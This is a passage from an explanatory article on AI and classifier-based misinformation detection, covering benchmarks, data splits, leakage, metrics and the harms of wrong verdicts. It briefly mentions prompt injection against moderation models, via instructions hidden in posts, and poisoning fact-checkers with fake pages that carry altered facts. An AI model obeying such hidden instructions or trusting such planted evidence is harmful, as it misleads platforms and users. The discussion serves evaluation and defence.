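The program adds up the quality scores on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. One neighbour's support gives the rumour 0.50 against 0.95, so the program rejects it. A second neighbour raises the rumour's total to 1.00, so the program accepts it, even though the second neighbour may have got the story from the first. CoVer therefore has a final step in which the model checks whether the supporting items confirm the claim independently or merely repeat it.

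CoVer counts ties and claims with insufficient evidence as "refuted", so it would label a true claim that nobody has written about as refuted. On posts from X with conflicting Community Notes, its accuracy was 86.0%. That is a small improvement on always answering "refuted", which would be right for 81.5% of the posts in the full dataset. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two categories, was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

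A system's written explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, built a system that receives a professional fact-checker's verdict and writes an article to justify it, as the competition's rules allowed. If the model mentions a source without citing it, the software adds a citation at the end. The software also lists sources the model never saw, describing them as "consulted" but inaccessible. Truong and Tian acknowledge that these steps do not check whether a source supports the sentence attached to it. The system came third of nine, mainly because it scored 0.902 for covering the evidence, compared with 0.329 for the organisers' baseline. Readers could not tell from a long list of citations how the program had added them.

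### Where the earlier choices go

When a language model replaces a trained classifier, the definition of misinformation goes in the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this change in content moderation, where software used to learn written rules indirectly, from examples people had labelled according to them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model released for this purpose. Developers supply their own policy each time they use it and can revise the policy without retraining the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) agrees that editing a sentence is an attractive way to change a rule, but argues that such a system is too unstable to rely on alone. One reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a post.

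When a language model checks claims by searching for evidence, its ground truth depends on the sources it searches and how it ranks the results. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". Given only the claim and the speaker, standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. When models could also consult summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

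But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the right article was among the top three search results 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to find the verdict and copy it. That is useful because people keep repeating old falsehoods, but it is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new claim. A builder who fills the search collection with PolitiFact's articles also adopts PolitiFact's choice of claims and its treatment of half-truths, much as MuMiN's builders adopted fact-checkers' choices by training on their verdicts.

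The label scheme sets the answers the prompt allows, which greatly affects accuracy. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 correctly classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it had to choose between true and false. With six ratings, its accuracy ranged from 10% on "true" claims to 47% on "mostly true" ones.

### One post under two prompts

This invented example has not been tested on a real model. A post reads, "Lab tests have found a banned pesticide in our tap water." The water company's report confirms that one sample contained the pesticide, at a fiftieth of the legal limit.

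| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | Misinformation is a claim that the best available evidence contradicts. | Misinformation is content presented as fact that is false, or that leads most readers to a conclusion the evidence does not support. |
| What the model checks | Whether a laboratory found the pesticide | The same, and whether the water is unsafe |
| Evidence it needs | The company's report | The report, the legal limit and health advice |
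| Verdict | Not misinformation | Misinformation |
| Reason | The report confirms the finding. | Readers will conclude that the water is dangerous, and the amount was far below the limit. |

Each verdict is correct under the definition in its prompt. The definition also changed what the model had to look up, so a builder who switches from prompt A to prompt B may need a better search tool too. Another weakness of prompt B is that the model has to guess what most readers would conclude, because no platform will survey readers about every post.

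If the builder also allowed the answer "accurate but needs context", the model might give it with either prompt, and the platform could then add the legal limit to the post instead of demoting it.

Builders intend changes like the one from A to B, but verdicts can also change when a builder rewords the prompt without meaning to alter the definition. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on identical content, and *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) mentions large swings in accuracy from minor rephrasing. Both papers make these points while reviewing earlier work, so they are weak evidence of how much the newest models' verdicts vary with wording.

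In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked a model to write a passage supporting or criticising a claim, then used the passage to search for evidence. The model refused more often when asked to support the claim, and the two kinds of passage led to significantly different documents, but the final verdicts remained fairly stable.

A builder can measure how much the prompt's wording affects verdicts by writing five versions that mean the same thing, running 500 posts through each and counting the posts whose verdict changes. *Case as Judge* proposes storing past decisions instead. A new post's verdict comes from a vote among sufficiently similar past cases, and the platform changes its policy by relabelling the cases. This avoids the wording problem, but the builder must again maintain a labelled dataset.

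### How accurate language models are

Language models did poorly in early tests. The *Truth over Tricks* experiment on misleading tone also included two small 2024 models, Mistral and Llama 3, that had not been trained for the task. The table compares their average accuracy with that of two trained classifiers.

| Model | Original texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no training | 53.9% | 54.3% |
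| Llama 3, no training | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 6.7% |

The language models' accuracy changed less because they had no training set from which to learn the false link between tone and label. It was also already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

Web search did not reliably help the models of that period. When Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 web access, its F1-score rose from 42.0% to 56.5% on the IFND dataset but fell from 50.7% to 44.8% on LIAR. DeVerna and colleagues found that search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50. The claims they tested were old, though, and in 46% of its answers GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page. Versions with built-in step-by-step reasoning gained only 0.06 on average.

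*VeriTaS* is a better guide to newer models. It tested them on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training had ended, and excluded any evidence published after each claim. Half of the claims were "intact", meaning accurate and not misleading, and half were "compromised". An answer close to "uncertain" counted as wrong, so some of the low scores without search may come from uncertain answers.

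| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.3% | 59.6% |

The team prefers another measure, the mean squared error. Both the model and the answer key place each claim on a scale from −1 (compromised) to +1 (intact), and the error for each claim is the square of the difference. Completely reversing a verdict gives an error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, while answering 0 gives an error of only 1. Claude Opus 4.6 with search had the lowest mean squared error, 0.183, the same as reversing one verdict in every 22 and getting the rest exactly right. The team considers 0.1 acceptable. Two systems built for fact-checking did worse than the plain models they ran on.

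Several models were biased towards judging claims "compromised". Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.05 on compromised claims and 1.21 on intact ones. On a real platform, where most posts are legitimate, this bias would produce many false positives. Claude Opus 4.6 with search did not have this bias, with errors of 0.20 on compromised claims and 0.16 on intact ones. The bias may look different on real posts, because most of the intact claims were corrected versions of false ones that language models had written.

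Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a competition on scientific claims, GPT-5.5 had an F1-score of 84.5% and Claude Fable 5 had 86.3% on the development data for one task. That task supplies the relevant table or figure, so the models did not have to find evidence. *Althea* (2026) reports that ChatGPT with GPT-5 judged all ten of its test claims correctly, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

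### Events after training and breaking news

A language model's knowledge stops at some date before its release. *VeriTaS* found that without search, the models' average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before that date to more than 0.8 on later ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Testing a model on old claims therefore overstates how well it will do on new ones, because the fact-checks may have been in its training data.

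Searching for evidence helps only if someone has already published it. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,392 claims about news events in November 2025. The models received the evidence available three days before each event, on the day, or three days after. They could answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", and the correct answer depended on what the evidence could establish at that point.

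With the earliest evidence, "ambiguous" was the correct answer for 84% of the claims, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten GPT-5.2, which scored 80.7%. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 of 0.64, compared with about 0.30 for the constant answer, is better evidence that it could tell the cases apart. Llama 3.3 scored only 23.7% because it kept giving definite verdicts on events that had not happened yet. Three days after the event, the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 82%. A full system might score higher, because the stored evidence consisted of page titles, sources and dates instead of whole articles. A language model wrote the claims, and people then checked them.

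The most useful label a model can give a rumour in its first hour is "can't tell", but a prompt that permits only "misinformation" and "not misinformation" doesn't allow it.

### Altered evidence, other languages and political slant

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested how two small models judge false claims when the evidence is incomplete or altered. The models received the claims with articles that debunked them, after software had removed the sentences that stated the verdict. With intact English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B refuted 80% of the claims. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences cut this to 56%, and altering details in the same proportion cut it to 22%. The prompt told the model to rely on the evidence, so it was following instructions. Someone who wants to mislead such a system could publish pages that look like good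 sources and change a few facts.

The same model refuted 71% of the claims in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English first raised the rate to 64% for Greek and 51% for Romanian. Every scored claim was false, so a model that refuted everything would have scored perfectly, and the test doesn't measure how often the models would reject true claims.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) also found that older models were weaker in under-represented languages. The gap seems smaller for large recent models. In the *VeriTaS* test, Claude Opus 4.6 with search had an error of 0.17 in English and 0.19 in other languages, but GPT-5.2 still had an error of 0.26 in English and 0.39 in other languages.

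DeVerna and colleagues found that the websites OpenAI's search models cited mostly had high reliability ratings and Twitter audiences that leaned towards the Democrats. This was still true after they removed PolitiFact. The lean may partly reflect which American outlets get high ratings, and it doesn't make the verdicts wrong. But a conservative user who opens the links may reasonably wonder who chose them, and a builder who controls the ranking of sources should be able to explain how they were chosen.

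### What the builder gains and loses

The main advantage of using a language model is that there is no training set to become outdated. A builder can change the definition in an afternoon, and the model can't learn a shortcut from a badly assembled collection of tweets. It can still have biases from its original training, and the builder has to keep the search collection up to date.

One drawback is that the same post can get different verdicts on different occasions, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. For one of the CheckThat! tasks, the organisers had GPT-4o mini produce 20 lines of reasoning about each claim, and teams had to pick out the ones that led to the correct verdict. Suppose a model calls a borderline post misinformation in 80% of runs. Two people who publish the same words will then get different verdicts 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Taking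 the majority of five independent runs cuts this to about 11%, at five times the cost. Builders can also turn the randomness down, as DeVerna and colleagues did, but the model may then make the same mistake every time.

Wrong verdicts also come with persuasive reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models' reasoning about scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. Only 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's lines of reasoning matched the human ones, but 87% counted as acceptable, because most of those that didn't match were still relevant, sufficient and grounded in evidence. Its verdicts were nevertheless poor. In Shah's experiment, two stronger models graded the explanations, and the grades fell more slowly than accuracy as the evidence got worse. A moderator who reads only the explanation could easily approve a wrong verdict.

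The builder may also come to depend on one supplier. DeVerna and colleagues caution that their results may change as companies update their models, and a platform's own tests go out of date for the same reason. A model that the builder can download and keep doesn't change unless the builder changes it. Gemma 4, one such model, was only about two percentage points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 in the *VeriTaS* test with search, so a builder may lose little accuracy by keeping a fixed copy.

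## Testing the classifier

A classifier's test score measures its agreement with whoever supplied the labels, and those labels may not reflect what each article says. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled articles by their publisher, then read 157 of them, drawn from every class of publisher and political leaning. Only 30 looked clearly unreliable on their own. Of those, 26 came from publishers with bad ratings, but many other articles from the same publishers looked normal. Under publisher labels, accepting one of these normal-looking articles counts as an error.

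The score also applies only to data like the test data. In *Is Automated Content Moderation Going to Solve Our Misinformation Problems?* (2023), Horne writes that a classifier trained on American news may make mistakes on British news, as may one trained on articles with one political leaning when it classifies articles with the other. Horne calls the prediction a coin toss if an article looks nothing like the training data. The score also doesn't measure what happens after a platform acts on a wrong answer, which researchers have hardly studied.

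### Why accuracy misleads on unbalanced data

A program that flags every claim in MuMiN is about 95% accurate, because about 95% of them are misinformation. Its precision on misinformation is 0.95 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1-score of

2 × 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 + 1) = 0.974.

Its F1-score on factual claims is 0, because it never recognises one, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.49.

A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its accuracy barely changes. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims, mostly from 2020, without any evidence, then asked again with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims the model labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it labelled correctly rose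 from 85% to 94%. It was now calling nearly everything false, which had little effect on accuracy because 68% of the claims were false. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

Macro-F1 has a weakness of its own, which is that half of it may depend on very few examples. If the true recall is p and the test set contains n examples of the category, the measured recall will usually fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

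of it. For a recall of 80% and the 13 or so factual claims in the smallest MuMiN test set, that is 22 percentage points either way. Getting it down to five points takes about 250 examples.

### Ways to split the data

Suppose three neighbours post the rumour about the hospital's emergency department in almost the same words. A random split may put two of the posts in the training set and one in the test set. The classifier then labels the third post correctly by matching it to the other two. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model received information about the test answers before the test.

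Builders prevent it by keeping related examples together. Which examples count as related depends on what the classifier will have to cope with.

| Split | How the builder makes it | What the score estimates | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides where each example goes | Performance on more posts about the same events from the same sources | Finding bugs, and as a comparison for the other splits |
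| Event | All examples about an event go in the same set | Performance on an event the model has never met | Rumours and breaking news |
| Time | Everything before a date is for training, everything after it for testing | Performance in the months after launch | Any classifier that will run for a while between updates |
| Publisher or account | All items from a source go in the same set | Performance on unfamiliar sources | Judging new websites or new users |
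| Topic | A whole subject, such as health, stays out of training | Performance on a subject missing from the training data | Extending a classifier to a new field |

A time split can still let an old hoax into both the training and test sets, because people keep reposting old hoaxes. This overlap is realistic if old hoaxes will also appear when the classifier is in use, but the builder should report results for new and recurring claims separately.

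Many published tests are easier than the job the classifier is supposed to do. Xiao and Mayer found that 42% of the article-level papers in their review trained a classifier on one or a few chosen stories, such as the 2016 US election, and tested it on other articles about the same stories. Only one of the claim-level methods had results from a real-time test, although slow human fact-checking was often the stated motivation for the work.

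### MuMiN under two splits

For MuMiN, Nielsen and McConville grouped the claims by text similarity, which produced clusters about particular events or subjects. They put the smallest clusters in the validation set until it held at least 10% of the claims, filled the test set in the same way, and trained on the rest. They then repeated the experiment with random splits. The table gives the macro-F1 in per cent, first for new events and then for a random split.

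| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, text model | 54.5 → 71.1 | 57.5 → 73.6 | 52.8 → not reported |
| Tweets, graph model | 56.1 → 74.9 | 54.1 → 89.5 | 61.5 → 79.8 |
| Claims, text model | 62.6 → 58.9 | 55.9 → 62.8 | 57.9 → 61.5 |
| Claims, graph model | 58.0 → 48.5 | 57.7 → 61.4 | 59.8 → 62.6 |

On tweets in the medium dataset, the graph model scored 89.5% under a random split but 54.1% on new events. A builder relying on the random split would have chosen the wrong model, because the graph model scored 16 points higher than the text model on that split but about three points lower on new events.

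For claims, the gap was only three to seven points on the medium and large datasets, and on the small one the random split gave lower scores. This reversal may be noise, because the small test set contains so few factual claims. Tweets and claims most likely differ because MuMiN has about two Twitter threads per claim, both labelled with the claim's label. A random split can put one thread in the training set and the other in the test set, whereas each claim appears only once. Nielsen and McConville did not test this explanation.

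Their event split is a hard test, but it doesn't measure how a classifier from 2019 would have performed at the start of the pandemic. The COVID-19 cluster contains about half of all the claims, and because it is the largest, it always ends up in the training set. The clusters also ignore dates, so a model may train on claims from 2021 and be tested on claims from 2015.

### Six kinds of change in 4.2 million articles

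Verhoeven and colleagues built their dataset, *misinfo-general*, to measure which changes between training and use reduce a classifier's performance most. They trained mainly the final layers of DeBERTa, the text model from the shortcut experiments, to label articles reliable or unreliable. They held back different parts of the data to test six kinds of change: time, event, topic, publisher, political leaning and type of misinformation.

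The share of unreliable articles differed between these tests, which makes F1-scores hard to compare. They therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP, TN, FP and FN for true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. A hypothetical classifier that catches 80 of 100 misinformation posts and wrongly flags 40 of 900 legitimate ones has an MCC of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.73. If half the posts were misinformation and the classifier made errors at the same rates, its F1 would rise to 0.87 but its MCC only to 0.76.

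| Held back from training | MCC on familiar material | MCC on held-back material |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
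| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| "Questionable sources" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The classifier had most trouble with unfamiliar kinds of publisher. After training on left-leaning and centrist publishers, it could barely sort right-leaning ones. It also did badly on "questionable sources" it had not trained on, perhaps because these sites imitate reliable news. Conspiracy sites were easier, probably because they cover different topics. Performance did not drop with COVID-19, apparently because established publishers covered it much as they covered everything else.

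When models were tested on a different year from the one they were trained on, the average score fell by 0.13, slightly more than for new publishers. Much of the drop came from 2017, on which models from every later year scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Distance in time doesn't explain this well, since the 2018 model scored 0.29 on 2017 and the 2022 model scored 0.33. The 2017 collection was by far the smallest, and scores were generally higher between years that shared more publishers. Losses among the other years were modest. The 2020 model, for example, scored 0.47 on its own year and 0.45 on 2022.

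This goes against a common view that the main weakness of labelled data is its age. Xiao and Mayer criticise researchers for relying on LIAR, which dates from 2017, and Horne cites research in which classifiers did worse on later events. But Verhoeven and colleagues tested only one way that data can age. Each publisher kept the same rating for all six years, so no label could go out of date, as PolitiFact's verdict on the laboratory leak did. Their time test also used only publishers the model already knew, but new sites keep appearing on real platforms.

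For articles, a builder with a limited budget would probably do better to add publishers than to collect newer articles from the same ones. In another of the experiments, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5 when the training set kept only the most prolific publisher of each class, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. For fact-checked claims, old training data is still a serious problem, because verdicts change and short posts depend heavily on the event they are about.

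A single average also conceals differences between groups. Using a statistical model, Verhoeven and colleagues estimated how often the classifier was right about a typical publisher of each kind:

| Publisher's rating | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Questionable source | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Satire (labelled unreliable) | 7% | none | 14% |

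The classifier flagged about 21% of the articles from a typical reliable publisher on the right, three times the rate for one in the centre. It also missed more articles from questionable right-leaning sources than from other questionable sources, so changing the threshold would not fix both problems.

### When a language model has seen the answer

A language model may have read the fact-checks in training, so even a careful split can't rule out leakage. Builders therefore usually test it on claims newer than its training data. *VeriTaS* adds new claims every quarter, with updates promised until at least the end of 2028.

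*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether newer claims are new to a model. The study used 901 claims that fact-checkers published in the last three months of 2025. Six language models each wrote a fact-checking article about every claim from memory. Another model extracted the evidence from these articles and from the professional ones, and software measured how closely the two sets of evidence matched. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough on all three similarity measures for the claim to count as potentially contaminated.

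One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could refute it from his birth year, 2006, and the rule that senators must be at least 30. Another was about an English town that cancelled its fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a sleeping walrus.

With web search, all six models did worse on the uncontaminated claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on the contaminated claims, 61.2%, but scored only 49.9% on the uncontaminated ones, where GPT-5.2 came first with 52.8%. On the 154 claims that counted as new for all six models, no model reached 56%. There were three possible verdicts, so guessing would score well below 50%. Only 19 of the 154 claims were true, so a few answers could change the models' ranking.

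"Contamination" is a harsh word for some of these cases. A fact-checking program should be able to work out that a 22-year-old can't be a senator, and it could do the same in use. The uncontaminated claims may also be harder for other reasons, such as being more obscure. Results for the two groups are still worth reporting separately, because a platform that wants help with breaking news will mostly get the harder claims.

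Search can leak answers too, if it finds pages published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of fact-checked claims. Qwen3-14B was right about 78.2% of the claims when it received only evidence from before the claim and 84.4% when it received everything. But for just over half of the claims, they could find no dated earlier evidence, so the model had nothing to read in the first test. On the remaining claims, later evidence raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which they treat as the most that hindsight could account for. Later evidence made no difference on another dataset, QuanTemp++, because nearly all the evidence was older than the claims.

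Publisher labels have a similar problem. On a sample of 28,000 articles from *misinfo-general*, a reasoning model from DeepSeek had an MCC of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained classifiers. But its reasoning often included publishers' names and reputations. Since the labels are ratings of publishers, the model may have been reproducing something close to the labels from its training data.

### When the label says wrong and the answer is right

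Fixed labels cause another difficulty with systems that explain their verdicts. Thibault and colleagues found that when GPT-4 with web search gave a verdict that differed from the label, it sometimes had good reasons. It faulted the claim "Vietnam is a place" because Vietnam is a country, not just a place, and was marked wrong. In another case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the dataset contained only the statement, which was true.

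Two experts then read samples of the system's reasoning on three datasets:

| Dataset | Answer differed from the label: reasoning valid / invalid | Answer matched the label: reasoning valid / invalid |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 55 / 30 of 100 | 76 / 1 of 100 |
| FEVER | 38 / 34 of 100 | not examined |
| MM-COVID | 39 / 3 of 70 | 89 / 0 of 100 |

If a system matches the labels on 70 of 100 claims like those in LIAR-New, and 55% of its 30 "errors" are defensible, about 16 of those answers also deserve credit. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy against fixed labels gives a reasonable lower limit on the performance of such systems but a very poor upper limit. A builder therefore can't use this accuracy score alone to compare a language model with a classifier that returns only a category, and small differences in the score between two language models mean little.

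The experts' judgement is also an uncertain standard, since they agreed on only 60% of the LIAR-New cases before discussing them. The label score and the score from reading the explanations are both useful, but the first penalises defensible answers and the second probably accepts some bad ones.

Thibault and colleagues also tried to automate the reading. They gave GPT-4 the system's explanation and a professional fact-check of the same claim and asked it to score the contradictions between them from 0 to 10. They counted an explanation as valid if it scored 3 or less. This agreed with the experts 68% of the time, but the researchers had picked the cut-off that gave the best result. Among the mismatched answers that the experts classed as valid or invalid, 65% were valid, so labelling all of those valid would have been nearly as accurate. The researchers do not recommend this method as the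 main way of judging a system.

Their broader proposal is Evaluation Quality Assurance, a check of the test that researchers would report as part of their method. Researchers first examine the data and the scoring, at a minimum by reading 25 random examples that the system got right and 25 that it got wrong, with the input, output and label side by side. The audits for revealing words, dates and impossible claims are also part of this step. Researchers then state which problems they could not rule out, including differences between the test and real use. The check takes an afternoon to do and a paragraph to report, and it would have exposed the Vietnam problem immediately. It works less well against leakage, which is hard to see in individual examples.

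### A test plan

Suppose a platform wants a classifier to choose posts for its fact-checkers to read. The builder has 10,000 labelled posts, 2,000 of them misinformation. Before splitting them, the builder groups near-copies and posts about the same claim, and keeps each group together in every split except the random one. The results might look like this:

| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "not misinformation" | 0.44 |
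| Random split | 0.86 |
| Events absent from training | 0.68 |
| The most recent three months | 0.66 |
| Accounts absent from training | 0.61 |

The builder should publish the 0.66 first, alongside the other scores, because the classifier will run on future posts. The low score on new accounts suggests that the classifier partly relies on who is posting. The builder should also report precision and recall for each category, and the same figures by language, topic, political leaning and type of account, with the number of examples behind each. Results for satire should have their own row, because a classifier can get nearly all satire wrong and still have a decent average.

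The next step is a silent trial, in which the classifier scores new posts for a few weeks but the platform takes no action. The trial is important because collections of fact-checks differ greatly from what people see online. In *Fact-check?*, Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts that users had doubted, excluding those on which it gave no clear verdict. That share is far higher than in MuMiN, where about 5% of claims are factual, although Grok makes mistakes and the posts people doubt are not typical.

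Suppose the classifier scores 200,000 posts and flags 2,000. Fact-checkers read 300 of the flagged posts and find that 60% are misinformation, which implies about 1,200 in all. They also read 1,000 unflagged posts and find three that are misinformation. That suggests the classifier missed about 594 among the other 198,000, so its recall is 1,200 / 1,794, or 67%. Because three is a small number, the true rate among unflagged posts could plausibly be anything from under one to nearly nine in 1,000, which puts recall between about 40% and 90%. The fact-checkers can narrow this range by reading more of the posts that scored just below the threshold, as long as the builder corrects for oversampling them.

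At least three fact-checkers should label each post independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, and the builder should keep every label, not just the majority label. *Fact-check?* cites an experiment in which three professionals rated 188 posts. They agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. A classifier can't credibly score 95% when it is tested against people who disagree that often.

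Several results should make a builder suspect that a score is inflated:

- The random split gives a much higher score than the splits by event, time or source.
- A model that receives only the date, the account name or a handful of common words does almost as well as the full classifier.
- Accuracy is high, but recall on one category is close to zero.
- The classifier agrees with the labels more often than fact-checkers agree with each other.
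- A language model does much worse on claims from after its training ended, or when it can read only pages that existed at the time of the claim.
- The score collapses when someone rewrites the posts to evade the classifier. Only one article-level paper in Xiao and Mayer's review tried this, and accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

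## What wrong verdicts do, and to whom

Suppose a hospital's emergency department has closed for the night, and a platform's software flags a post saying so as misinformation. The platform ranks the post lower, fewer neighbours see it, and someone with chest pains drives to the hospital and finds the department closed. If the department is open and the software misses a false rumour that it has closed, the same person may drive to a hospital further away. An F1-score counts each mistake as one error, but wrongly flagging the true post also harms its author.

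### When a platform flags an accurate post

How a wrong verdict harms a post's author depends on what the platform does. A lower ranking means fewer readers, removal means the post is gone, and a warning notice makes the author look careless or dishonest to friends. Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 US election season (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, 2022). Even a 1% error rate would mean 1.8 million wrongly labelled messages.

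Wrong flags can also add up for one person, since Meta ranks all of an account's posts lower after repeated "False" ratings. If a program scans every post and wrongly flags 1% of the accurate ones, someone who writes 300 accurate posts a year should expect about three wrong flags and has a 95% chance of at least one. Real errors would be less evenly spread, because a program that wrongly flags angry posts as false will keep flagging the people who write them.

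Authors can usually appeal a wrong verdict. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that platforms tend to accept a low error rate for the sake of efficiency, which leaves a minority of users to deal with the appeals process. UnHerd got the label on its laboratory-leak article removed the next morning, but as a magazine it could complain in public, which most people can't do. Slow appeals may also do little good. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, cite evidence that most engagement with misinformation happens within about its first 30 hours. If accurate news loses readers as fast, an appeal that succeeds after three days restores a post that hardly anyone will still read.

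Platforms sometimes limit the reach of a story before anyone knows whether it is accurate. They did this in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, to a New York Post story that claimed to reveal secret emails about a meeting with Joe Biden. Fortune's *The perils of letting social media titans correct misinformation* (2020) compared the platforms to a referee deciding on a penalty kick in overtime. If a platform limits a story wrongly, it can restore the story later, but by then people may have voted without seeing it.

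Some people probably stop writing about a subject after a classifier wrongly flags one of their posts. Nobody can count the posts they decide not to write, so no error rate includes this harm, which could be large or negligible.

### What a wrong label does to readers

A label also harms readers if it makes them doubt something true. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone, with professional fact-checks, with ChatGPT's fact-checks, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-checks.

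At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than current models. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and being unsure about 13.

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Professional fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. But belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by almost 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points.

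Samples of four and two headlines are very small, so these figures may depend heavily on the particular stories. The direction is still believable, because people took ChatGPT's mistakes seriously, and willingness to share the three true headlines it judged correctly also rose, by 11 points.

In this experiment, professional fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points and barely changed belief in false ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from confirming accurate news, which a false positive undermines.

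Readers don't seem to distrust a fact-check simply because AI helped make it. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants. Some readers were told that the fact-checks were the work of people and others that they were made with AI's help, and the fact-checks still persuaded readers who were told about the AI. The poor results for ChatGPT therefore probably came more from what it wrote, including its 15 answers of "unsure", than from readers' attitude to AI.

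The effect of a verdict may still depend on the reader's politics. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment with posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes, in which AI fact-checking worked mostly for progressives. If the same holds when the AI is wrong, its errors would mislead mostly progressives.

A label can make people doubt a headline even when the label isn't about accuracy. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that participants were sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated" even when the headlines were true or written by people, because participants assumed that AI had done all the work. Its first experiment recruited almost 2,000 Americans.

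Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5. The best ones in the *VeriTaS* test were right about 90% of claims when they could search the web. Fewer true stories therefore get a wrong label, but there is little reason to think each wrong label does less damage. People who rely on a model may also believe its mistakes more readily.

### When misinformation gets through

A false post that the classifier misses stays in circulation, and people who see a claim repeatedly find it easier to believe, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a longer list that includes some of them. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* lists studies that found the effect in people aged 5 to 80,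 and with trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

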